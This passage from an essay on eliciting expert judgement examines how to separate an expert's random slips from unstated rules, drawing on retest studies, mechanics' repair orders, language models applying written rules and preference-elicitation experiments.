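*Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, by Kirwan and Currey, used repeated cases, which give a way to divide the remainder. Seven rheumatologists assessed the same 50 paper patients twice, a year apart, and made duplicate judgements on each occasion.

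| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Duplicate judgements on the same occasion | 0.76 |
| Judgements one year apart | 0.70 |
| Predictions of the fitted models, one year apart | 0.83 |

As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.76 between duplicates means that 24% of the variation came from inconsistency within a single occasion. Changes over the year accounted for only about another 6%, so the doctors' standards shifted little. The models were more consistent than the doctors because fitting a model averages out many of the slips.

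The lens model equation can also give a rough idea of what those models missed. The correlation over one year, 0.70, takes the place of *r*<sub>a</sub>, and *G* is 0.83. If the models explained 60% of the variation in each year's judgements, *C* would be about 0.5, meaning that half of the variation they missed recurred a year later. If they explained 75%, *C* would be about 0.3. In either case, what the models missed would include a good deal of policy as well as noise.

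If the Australian doctor whose model explained 45% of the variation in judgements was as consistent as these seven, about 31% of the variation was repeatable but not captured by the model. The doctor whose model explained 94% was probably more consistent than the seven, although a model fitted to only 50 patients may also have picked up some noise.

These calculations measure what a linear model misses, which may include rules the expert has stated. For example, a doctor might say, "I worry about stiffness only when the joints are swollen too", but a model that gives stiffness and swelling separate weights would miss this rule. To find an unstated rule, we have to compare the repeatable part of the expert's judgements with what the expert said.

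### Rules that experts state and rules that programs learn

Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one stated by an expert and the other learned by a program from examples. The learned rules diagnosed new cases more accurately, but this does not show where the expert had slipped. The expert might have used a rule without stating it, stated a rule badly, or misdiagnosed some plants. An accuracy score does not distinguish between these possibilities. To do that, researchers would need the expert to judge the same plants again and comment on the conflicts.

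In *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (2011), Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues used a program to learn rules from 156 breast-cancer cases. The rules diagnosed 134 cases, 86% of them correctly, and gave no answer on the other 22. The researchers asked a radiologist about the rules and report comments on three, two of which the radiologist trusted. The third diagnosed cancer when there were more than 30 calcium deposits, with a large volume and moderate density. It was right in every test case it covered, but the radiologist considered it risky. It is unclear from the comment whether the radiologist knew of an exception that was missing from the data or simply distrusted the rule.

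They had also worked out the radiologist's own rules indirectly, by describing combinations of features and asking whether each suggested cancer. The radiologist agreed that adding a suspicious feature could never make a case less suspicious, so one answer often settled others, and thirteen questions were enough to cover 32 combinations of the main features. This shortcut can also spread a slip, because a mistaken "yes" to one combination automatically becomes a "yes" to every combination that adds a suspicious feature.

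An expert's comment can also reveal a model's error. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid, partly because it rated cloudy patches in the lungs as unlikely. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a patch in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. The system appears to have missed the patch in the image, and might have interpreted it as the radiologist did if it had detected it.

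### Two mechanics and a formula

*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 1988) shows how differently two experts can react to the same kind of correction. The researchers asked experienced motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check the possible causes of five engine problems to find the fault as quickly as possible. One mechanic declined to give rules, saying that his methods came from long experience. Two others gave an order for each problem.

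These two also estimated how long each check would take and how likely each fault was. If exactly one part is faulty and every check is conclusive, the fastest order on average runs from the smallest *c*/*p* to the largest, where *c* is the time a check takes and *p* is the probability of that fault. This is because, if check *j* comes immediately before check *k*, swapping them saves *c*<sub>*j*</sub>*p*<sub>*k*</sub> − *c*<sub>*k*</sub>*p*<sub>*j*</sub> minutes on average, which is positive whenever *c*<sub>*j*</sub>/*p*<sub>*j*</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>*k*</sub>/*p*<sub>*k*</sub>.

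One mechanic's estimates for an engine that idled badly were as follows.

| Possible fault | Minutes to check | Probability | Mechanic's order | Formula's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed needs adjusting | 15 | 26% | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged jet | 30 | 11% | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 53% | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 30 | 11% | 4 | 4 |

He put the most likely fault third, although it was one of the two quickest to check. By his own estimates, his order would take 50 minutes on average and the formula's would take 32. Across both mechanics, the formula's order was faster for seven of the ten combinations of mechanic and problem, and it cut the expected time by an average of 14%. The mechanics' estimates would have had to be off by a factor of about 2.5 to remove this advantage.

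Kalagnanam and Henrion then showed the two mechanics the results. Both agreed the new orders were practical. The mechanic in the table was a little surprised, but after a careful explanation he accepted that the formula's order was better. The other rejected the formula's order because he thought it was better to follow the chain of causes through the engine, as his own order did.

The first mechanic seems to have given a rule that did not serve his own aim. The second had an unstated rule, or at least defended one once he saw the conflict. A retest would not have distinguished between them, because each could have repeated his usual order every time. Even the conversation leaves some doubt, since the mechanic who agreed may have deferred to the researchers, and the one who refused may have come up with his reason only when challenged. Kalagnanam and Henrion also suggest that mechanics' habits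 may have evolved to make a repair take as long as a customer would tolerate.

### How often is the gap an unstated rule?

These studies do not support a general percentage. They measure different things, such as cues, variation in ratings and minutes of work, and in the studies that repeated cases, nobody asked the experts to settle each conflict. The two mechanics split evenly, but two people are too few to give a rate.

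These studies suggest that an unstated rule is only one common reason for a consistent gap between what experts say and what they do. Evans and colleagues found many doctors who named cues that had little detectable effect on their decisions. If the curator says that trial size matters but includes small and large trials equally often, she may be describing what she believes a good curator should consider, rather than applying a hidden exception.

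Simple models explain experts' judgements better on some tasks than on others. The two British rheumatologists' judgements of current disease activity followed a simple model closely, while some Australian rheumatologists' judgements of improvement did not. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* reports a similar contrast among Irish family doctors assessing back pain. Regression models fitted their judgements of current severity better than their judgements of future disability. The doctors also gave more weight to motivation and self-esteem when judging future disability. The paper concludes that they were less consistent in these judgements, but the models could also have fitted worse because the doctors combined the cues in a more complicated way. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to have the doctors judge the same cases more than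 once.

The way researchers ask for the rules also matters. Asking doctors to rate the importance of 13 cues encourages them to name everything they know to be relevant. The mechanics had to commit to an exact order, so the researchers could identify each conflict and ask about it. The curator's rule "exclude industry-funded work" is similarly exact, so anyone can check her choices against it. If she had said only that funding is "very important", nobody could tell which of her choices departed from that.

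## What changes when a language model applies the rules?

Even if the curator's three rules are exact, her 15% departure rate is reliable only if someone applied them correctly to all 800 covered papers. A language model now often does this, reading the rules and an abstract and returning a verdict. That verdict can change between runs, with the wording of a rule, or with the choice of model. Some of the model's disagreements with the curator will therefore come from its own mistakes rather than from her slips or unstated rules.

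### Adding the model's errors

Let *r* be the probability that the model misapplies the rules, so that its verdict differs from the one they give when read as the curator meant them. If she always means to follow her rules, her choice and the model's verdict differ when exactly one of them is wrong. As with slips and departures, this gives a disagreement of

*e* + *r* − 2*er*.

With a slip rate of 5% and an *r* of 3%, that is 7.7%, or about 62 of the 800 papers. This is still about half of the 15%, so she must have meant some of her departures. To estimate how many, we can replace the slip rate in the earlier formula with 7.7%. The departure rate *d* is then (0.15 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.154), or 8.6%, which means 69 intended departures instead of 89.

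| Model's error rate (*r*) | Disagreement without any unstated rule | Estimated intended departures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 89 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 83 |
| 3% | 7.7% | 69 |
| 6% | 10.4% | 46 |
| 11.1% | 15.0% | 0 |

The highest possible agreement also falls. Rules that gave her intended choice on every paper would match 92.3% of her actual choices if this model applied them, compared with 95% if nobody misapplied them.

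The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of hers. If a badly written abstract misleads both of them, they give the same wrong verdict, so they don't disagree. In the extreme case, where the model errs only on papers that she also gets wrong, the two kinds of error would produce 2% disagreement instead of 7.7%. The calculation would then subtract too much and underestimate the effect of her unstated rules.

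### Running the model again

The easiest way to look for errors is to run the model twice on the same papers with the same instructions. If its errors are random and occur at rate *r*, the two verdicts on a paper differ with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), as in the curator's own retest. Two runs that differ on 2% of papers then imply an error rate of about 1%.

Measured error rates can be much higher. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models apply written principles to pairs of chatbot responses. For each principle, a model marked which response the principle favoured, or that it didn't apply. When the same model judged the same pair twice and found the principle applicable both times, it picked the same response 80.5% of the time. That is an error rate of about 11% by the formula, enough to explain all the curator's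 departures without any unstated rule. But a principle such as preferring "more specific and professional language" leaves far more to judgement than "exclude animal studies".

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available models three times each on several tasks. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. When they compared two chatbot conversations, the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On the summaries, newer and larger models were more consistent, so current systems may do better.

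Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and switching off this randomness makes every run give the same answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching it off also made verdicts on summaries slightly less accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. If someone switches off the randomness before estimating *r*, the runs will agree perfectly however many errors the model makes.

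### Misreadings that every run repeats

Suppose the model counts free tablets as industry funding, the misreading described earlier, and so wrongly excludes the same 16 papers on every run. It also makes about eight random errors per run. Its true error rate is about 24 in 800, or 3%, but comparing runs would reveal only the random errors, about 1%. A majority vote across runs would remove most of the random errors but none of the 16.

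*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an extreme case. Two small models scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and the other for 92.3%. Their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, although the human raters correlated 0.967 with one another. The more consistent model also scored responses 23 points too high on average. These were weak models, but the result shows that repeating the scoring reveals little about a steady bias.

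Rewording a rule can expose some of the model's misreadings. The funding rule might become "exclude studies that a company paid for" or "exclude studies with commercial sponsorship", once the curator has confirmed that she means the same thing by each. If the model's verdict on a trial with free tablets changes with the wording, the rule needs a definition. But if every version leaves open whether free tablets count, the model may misread them all in the same way.

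Two models may interpret the same rule differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked models from three companies to judge whether chatbot responses were "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous" under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the document. The researchers had used language models to generate test questions that forced a choice between competing values, so models should agree more often about a plain rule.

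*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses disagreement between models to find gaps in written rules. The work, done at Cisco, concerns content moderation, where a rule might define harassment in one paragraph. When models disagree about a conversation, an AI system traces the conflict to a passage in the rules and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The finished definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. With one-paragraph definitions, models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and the category. The strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000 when given the long definitions. A smaller model still disagreed roughly ten times as often, which Berlin and Swanda attribute to its trouble following the rules' logic.

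One recommendation is to compare models from different companies, because related models share biases. But even unrelated models can share a misreading, so their agreement does not show that their reading is what the curator meant.

### Checking a sample by hand

To catch a misreading that all the models share, someone who knows what the curator means has to apply the rules to a random sample of covered papers. If that person finds that the model misapplied the rules to six of 200 papers, the estimate of *r* is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. The number of intended departures could be from 46 to 83, before allowing for uncertainty in the curator's slip rate.

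People misapply rules too. Berlin and Swanda gave three people and three language models the same long definition of non-violent crime. The people disagreed among themselves on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. When a verdict reached by hand differs from the model's, the curator should settle how the rule applies by answering a general question, such as whether free tablets count as industry funding, before she learns which papers are affected. Otherwise, she may interpret the rule to fit the choices she has already made.

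### The order of checks

With *r* at 3%, the 120 disagreements would consist of about 21 misapplied rules, 35 slips and 64 intended departures. The first check should be whether the model applied the rule as the curator meant it, and the second whether she slipped. It is worth looking for a missing rule only after both checks.

In any other order, the model's errors can be mistaken for evidence about her. Suppose the model wrongly uses the funding rule to exclude a trial with free tablets that she correctly included. She will probably include it again on a retest, so her choice will look like a deliberate exception to the rule. The other trials with free tablets will form a cluster that looks like an unstated rule. During reconciliation, she would read on the screen that her rule excludes the trial when it does not, and she might change a correct choice.

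The first check also takes little of her time, because someone else can do most of it and bring her only the doubtful readings. It should cover all 120 disagreements as well as the random sample used to estimate *r*. Estimating *r* from the disagreements alone would give too high a figure, in this case 17%, as it would for her slip rate. Only about three of the 24 errors would be among the 680 papers on which the model's verdict matches her choice. Correcting all 24 would leave 102 disagreements, or 12.8% of the papers, and the earlier formulas for slips and departures would apply to those.

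### When the model fills the gaps

The curator's rules don't cover 200 papers, but a language model asked to "include or exclude" will probably answer anyway. It might exclude a publicly funded trial with 60 adults because rule 1 mentions 100 participants, or include it because it seems well designed. Suppose its answers match her choices on 130 of the 200. Her rules would then appear to cover every paper and match her choices on 81%, when they actually cover 80% of papers and match her choices on 85% of those. Her choices on the other 70 uncovered papers would look like departures from her rules.

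Clifford and colleagues found signs of such gap-filling when they compared two ways of using principles to choose between responses. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and the majority vote decided. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of comparisons, and the model that read the whole list matched human choices slightly more often (64.5% against 60.7%). Clifford and colleagues suggest that this model used its own background preferences to supply missing criteria and settle conflicts. With clearer principles, agreement between the methods rose to 78.4% and the accuracy gap shrank to about one percentage point.

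It is safer to ask the model about one rule at a time. For each rule, the model answers "applies", "does not apply" or "cannot tell", and copies the words in the abstract that support its answer. An ordinary program then combines the answers, gives exclusions precedence and returns "no rule applies" when none does. The model should not be given any of the curator's choices as examples, because it could then learn her unstated rules and present them as interpretations of the stated ones.

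The option to abstain also needs testing. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, repeated runs of the same model agreed on whether a principle applied only 87% of the time. One test is to include papers that the curator has confirmed fall outside her rules and count how many the model gives a verdict on. Another is to delete a rule. Without the funding rule, for example, the model should include every large industry-funded trial in people. If it still excludes some because of their funding, it has a bias that resembles her rule. The tests should also count abstentions on papers that a rule plainly covers, since a model told to be cautious may abstain too often.

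### Written principles and the choices of many people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares written rules with human choices. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four chatbot responses to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A language model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same responses according to the text of the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

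OpenAI turned the disagreements into two kinds of proposals. A *clarification* reworded a passage when people wanted something that already fitted the document's principles, and a *change of principle* was for cases where people did not share the principle. In one procedure, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read people's preferences and drafted changes, and a model checked the drafts against people's written reasons. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a response to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automatic procedure missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

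Clarifications correspond roughly to the first check on the curator's disagreements, and changes of principle to the last. OpenAI reported no repeated rankings, so there is no slip rate to compare with the 20% disagreement. Slips alone would be unlikely to produce disagreements that cluster by subject, but a misreading by the ranker or differences between participants could. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the document, which may have raised agreement. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they meant, a check that would be much easier with a single expert.

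Clifford and colleagues worked in the other direction, deriving principles from people's recorded choices. Two models given the same data produced lists that predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out choices, but the lists had little in common. One stressed understanding the user's concerns, and the other favoured practical advice and invitations to say more. A list can therefore predict choices without containing the rules behind them. Clifford and colleagues measured noise in the models that read the principles, but not in the people who made the choices, so they could not tell a person's slip from an unstated preference. They argue that labels that change with the reader should not be dismissed as ordinary noise. But much of the instability may be noise, since verdicts differed 19.5% of the time between runs of one model and 27.8% of the time between models.

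Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also started from people's choices, using seven datasets of preferences between chatbot responses. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguished the responses in each pair, then tested which features predicted people's choices. For 5,000 of the choices, they compared the features with the reasons people had written. A language model judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The other reasons may not have matched because they were too brief, because people misdescribed their preferences, or because the method missed the relevant feature.

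This method can identify consistent preferences, but it cannot measure how much of what they leave unexplained is noise. The features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a more complex model did. Movva and colleagues used that model to estimate the best possible prediction, but whatever it failed to predict could be slips or preferences it had not learned. A retest would show how consistent the people themselves were.

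Pooling many people's choices can also make one person's rule look like noise. In one dataset, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Estimating this preference separately for each person, from up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

In another collection, people often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of these choices and trained a model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The original choices followed a consistent pattern, so most were probably not slips, and the researchers changed them because they wanted a safer model. Someone who reversed the curator's rejections of single-site trials would likewise be replacing her judgement with their own.

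## When do repeated answers mislead?

People can make the same mistake every time they see an item, and someone who follows a fixed rule can give different answers on different days. The calculations so far can therefore mislead in both cases. Under them, a departure from the curator's rules that she repeats on the same paper counts as almost certainly intended, and if she changes her answer, one of the two answers counts as a slip.

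### Mistakes that come back

A mistake with a lasting cause breaks the assumption that slips on the two passes are independent.

By the earlier estimates, the curator meant to include about 31 large industry-funded trials, although her rules exclude them. Suppose instead that her screen shows the funder's name at the bottom of those records and she never scrolls that far. She wants to exclude industry-funded work, but she includes these trials on both passes because she doesn't know who paid for them. The retest would make all 31 look intentional. Removing them would lower the estimate of her intended departures from 89 to 58.

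Other lasting causes have the same effect. She might read "60 per group" as a total of 60 participants, and so reject two-group trials that have 120. She might falsely believe that trials at a single hospital are never properly randomised, and her 45 rejections of single-site trials would then come from that belief and her first stated rule. Or she might still be rejecting conference abstracts out of habit, because the last list she worked on did not allow them.

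A habit of clicking on one side of the screen can look like a preference. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. If each patient had always appeared on the same side, someone who always clicked on the left would have seemed perfectly consistent. The researchers swapped the sides at random, so someone with this habit would have chosen each patient about half the time.

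### Checks for a repeated mistake

A check has to change something that an ordinary retest keeps the same.

| Check | Sign of a mistake | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Put the funder's name beside the title | She now excludes the trial | The new position may make funding seem more important |
| Tell her how each single-site trial randomised its patients | She now includes the trial | She may take the information as a hint |
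| Ask for her reason as she decides | Her reason contains a factual error | She may give a respectable reason for a habit |
| Ask a second expert to record the facts | The second expert reads the paper differently | Both experts may share a false belief |

The layout check can give a clear result with few papers. When she sees 20 of the 31 industry-funded trials again with the funder's name beside the title, she should exclude about 19 if she had overlooked the name, but only about one if she had meant to include those trials.

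She cannot forget information once she has learned it, so this check should come after the blind retest. She should also receive correct but unimportant facts about some other papers. If she changes her verdicts on those papers too, she is probably responding to the hint.

The second expert should report what the paper says, such as the number of participants, without deciding whether to include the paper. Applying the curator's rules to those answers may still give a stricter verdict than the curator's own, as in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. A different verdict alone does not show that the curator misread anything, but if the two experts report different numbers of participants, one of them is wrong.

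### Rules whose answers change

An expert's verdict can depend on something nobody recorded with the item. The curator might include a drug trial only if her hospital currently stocks the drug. If the stock changes between passes, her answer will change too, although her rule has stayed the same. Chen and Liu distinguish this inconsistency, in which preferences vary with circumstances, from response error, in which a person misreports a fixed preference. We cannot tell the two apart from a second answer unless someone has recorded the circumstances.

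Her verdict can also depend on what she has already accepted. Suppose she wants at most five trials of any one drug, and 12 acceptable trials of the same drug reach her. She includes the first five. If all 12 return in a new random order and she starts a fresh list, each has a 5/12 chance of inclusion on each pass. The chance that her two answers to a trial differ is

2 × 5/12 × 7/12 = 49%.

She would change about six of the 12 answers while following her rule exactly. The new random order, which helps prevent repeated slips, causes these changes. To check for this, someone could save the list as it stood at each decision and show it to her again with the paper.

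Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that questions about single cases can miss such a rule altogether. They call a priority *inseparable* if what it recommends in one case can depend on the decisions in other cases. In their simplest example, there are two goods to give to two people. Someone who wants equal shares would give the first good to whichever person will not get the second. A question about the first good alone leaves the second undecided, so the reasons for giving the first good to each person cancel out.

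Suppose this person gives equality a weight of 90% and favouring Anna, a relative, a weight of 10%. Equality has no effect on the answers, so the answers favour Anna for both goods. A model that treats each answer separately will put all the weight on family and give Anna everything. That scores 0.10 by the person's weights, whereas giving one good to each recipient scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when the considerations cancel exactly, no number of these local questions can reveal how much weight the person gives to equality.

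### Varying on purpose

Some people change their answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten choices, each between two lotteries. An easy choice was between 100 tokens for certain and a lottery that usually paid 20 tokens and at most 101. A hard choice was between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and one that paid 32, 45 or 56.

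In one part of the experiment, each choice came up several times, far apart and without warning. In another, seven of the choices appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. A student who changed an answer in the second part could hardly have forgotten the earlier one.

| | Repeats far apart | Announced repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on at least one hard choice | 90% | 70% |
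| Switched on at least one easy choice | 3% | 6% |
| Switched on a particular hard choice | 39–51% | 33–48% |

Of those who switched during the announced repeats, 79% said they had done so on purpose, often to spread their risk. At least once, 29% of the students chose to have a computer flip a coin for them, even though this cost five cents. In three smaller experiments with a single announced choice, half the participants switched when the prizes were ten times larger, 34% when choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42% when dividing money among people.

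These students had a reason to vary their answers that the curator may lack. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round, so giving different answers amounted to holding a mixture of the two lotteries. All of the curator's verdicts count, but she might still alternate between two research groups with equally good trials to avoid favouring one.

Researchers also disagree about why people switch answers. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their results could fit a model in which preferences change even between consecutive questions. In a later experiment, *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), they found that most people chose to randomise in most questions when given the option. But in *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations for choosing a mixture. Adeney concluded that variability in people's choices explained far more cases than a taste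 for mixing or an inability to rank the options.

Telling the curator about repeats is a useful check too. If she knows she is judging the same paper three times and still varies her answer, she probably isn't misreading it, and someone can ask her why her answer varies.

### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study shows how much switching depends on the item. In the larger of their two experiments, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The main analysis covered the 52 of 82 participants who gave at least 300 answers.

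Three of the six pairs were easy, and more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The other three divided people. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards. On average, participants gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time for each easy pair and 86% to 88% of the time for each divisive one. Only five participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

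If the study had shown each divisive pair only twice, about one answer in five would have changed, judging by the averages and the spread between people. The formula would then have given a slip rate of about 11%, compared with less than 1% for the easy pairs. But the same people used the same screen for both kinds of pair, so they should have pressed the wrong button about equally often on each. Misreading may explain some of the gap, because overlooking one detail can reverse a close decision without affecting an easy one.

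Participants don't seem to have given their less common answers out of haste. On the divisive pairs, they took a median of eight seconds to give those answers and six to give their usual ones. After each choice, a window named the patient they were about to save and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of cases, which suggests they rarely pressed the wrong button, though the window would not have helped someone who had misread the patient's details.

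Participants also switched more often when the two patients scored similarly on the features they seemed to care about (consistency had a correlation of 0.43 with the difference in scores). This evidence is a little circular because the researchers estimated those scores partly from the same answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) suggests that people may also switch because they are still working out what they think.

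The same instability affects models fitted to the answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people on 73.4%. But when the researchers simulated someone who applied a fixed list of rules without error, the models agreed on only 88.6%, because each was trained on so few answers. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person might therefore have appeared even if that person had been consistent.

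### Indifference

People sometimes switch answers because they don't mind which option they get. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people chose between pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20 in total, and could select more than one pair. When offered two pairs, they selected both 16% of the time. Anyone who selected every pair on offer received one of them at random, so a person with a clear favourite had a reason not to select them all.

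If an experimenter had forced these people to choose, and they had picked at random each time, they would have changed half of those answers. That would be 8% of all their answers, close to the curator's 9.5%, and none of the changes would have been slips.

Her retest fits a similar account. Suppose that out of 200 papers, she always departs from the rules on 11, always follows them on 151, and tosses a coin for the other 38. On average, she would then change 19 answers between passes, depart on 30 papers in each pass, and depart both times on 20 or 21. The account with a 5% slip rate predicts the same numbers. But if she is tossing a coin, she has made no slips and firmly intends to depart on only 44 of the 800 covered papers.

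Asking her a third time about the 19 papers on which her answers differed would help to separate the two accounts. She should depart from the rules on about three of them if slips caused the changes, but on nine or ten if she is tossing a coin.

### What a forced answer does to the weights

Flanigan and Si's model distinguishes two reasons someone may be unable to choose: they may be indifferent or in conflict. Let *s*⁺ be the total weight of the considerations in favour of the first option, and *s*⁻ the total in favour of the second. The person is indifferent if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is below a threshold, because nothing important is at stake. The person is in conflict if the sum is above the threshold but the difference between *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ is small relative to the sum.

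With both thresholds at 0.25, the curator would be indifferent about a paper with 0.04 in its favour and 0.02 against. She would be in conflict over one with 0.45 in its favour and 0.40 against, since the difference, 0.05, is less than a quarter of the total. Flanigan and Si also examined 20 interviews from another kidney study and found at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, in 18 of them. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

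To see what happens when such people have to choose, Flanigan and Si simulated a person who weighs five features, using 40 random sets of weights. A learning program asked which of two options the person preferred and estimated the weights from the answers. The program assumed that the person always had a preference and reported it with ordinary random error. But when the person was indifferent or in conflict, one of three other methods settled the choice.

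| How the person settles a tie | On a retest, ties look like | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Slips | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature that favours either option | A rule | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the option most like themselves | A rule | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the program's choices were than the best available, as a share of the possible range. They were small on average but large in the worst cases. The estimated weights were further off, with errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum. When the person followed the most important feature, the program overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of the 40 runs. When the person chose whoever was most similar, the program shifted the weights towards the person's own characteristics in 35 runs.

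The last two methods break the same tie the same way every time. If the curator is torn about a group of trials and always decides by sample size, her retest will show a firm preference for large trials. A model fitted to her choices will give sample size too much weight on papers where she isn't torn.

Letting people say that they can't decide reduced the problem. In one set of simulations, the total error in the weights after 100 questions (at most 2) was 0.014 when the program used these answers, 0.16 when the person always chose and the program's assumptions about random error were correct, and 0.34 when the program discarded every undecided answer. Asking whether the person was indifferent or in conflict made almost no further difference, so one "can't decide" button may be enough. But the simulated people reported indecision honestly, and real people might use the button to avoid hard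 decisions.

### Deleting answers that look irrational

Health economists faced a similar problem in *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose between options, such as treatments, that differ in features like cost and waiting time. Some researchers deleted answers that seemed irrational. *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (Lancsar and Louviere, 2006) describes two kinds, those from people who failed a test of whether they preferred more of a good thing to less, and those from people who seemed to base their choices on only one feature.

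Lancsar and Louviere argue that some of these answers may express real preferences. Deleting them could also leave an unrepresentative sample and make the results less precise. They add that standard choice models may be able to handle such answers, because the models already allow for some randomness. Deleting every paper on which the curator changed her answer would remove some slips, but also many of her closest decisions, which show where her standard lies.

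In *Rationalising the 'irrational'* (2009), Ryan, Watson and Entwistle asked people to think aloud while answering such a survey, to find violations of three principles of rational choice and see how well the usual numerical tests detected them. One respondent, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009), was unemployed and could not afford £48. Cost mattered to this person at first, but "the cost was coming out of the equation" as the questions went on. From the answers alone, the respondent might have seemed careless about money or inconsistent between early and late questions. The spoken comments show that they had noticed the price and gradually stopped using it.

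### What choices cannot settle

A repeated mistake and an unstated rule can predict exactly the same choices. Suppose that, before the retest, someone thinks an unstated rule is three times as likely as a false belief to explain the curator's rejections of single-site trials. Both explanations predict that she will reject about 95% of these trials again. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the retest = odds before × (probability of the result under the rule / probability under the false belief).

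The two probabilities are equal, so the odds remain three to one, and a hundred more passes would not change them. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from how they err.

When an expert's repeated answers could reflect either a slip or an unstated rule, changing the layout or supplying a fact can distinguish the two, because they then predict different choices. But deciding which of her choices was the mistake still requires a standard independent of those choices. If she excludes more industry-funded trials once the funder's name is beside the title, someone has to judge whether the new layout corrected an oversight or led her to give funding too much weight.

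### Three standards for calling a choice a mistake

Under the standard of **considered endorsement**, a choice is a mistake if the person rejects it after thinking about it properly. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reconciliation stage used this standard, and so does the definition of intent. It lets the expert decide which of her own choices are mistakes. But she may endorse a choice only because she is misinformed, and reading an abstract carefully will not correct a false belief about how hospitals run trials.

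The economist John Harsanyi defended a stricter standard, defining a person's true preferences as those the person would have with all the relevant facts and after the most careful reasoning. Under this standard, the curator's false belief would count as a source of mistakes even if she never learned it was false. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe a fully informed curator, and experts often disagree about which facts are correct or relevant.

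Judging an expert's decisions by the purpose of the task can expose mistakes that the expert would defend, but it requires agreement about that purpose. Kalagnanam and Henrion judged the mechanics' repair sequences by how quickly they would find a fault. Ludwig and Mullainathan compared judges' decisions with the risks that the law tells judges to consider. Lancsar and Louviere's warning also applies here, since researchers who treat unexpected answers as errors may be imposing their own preferences.

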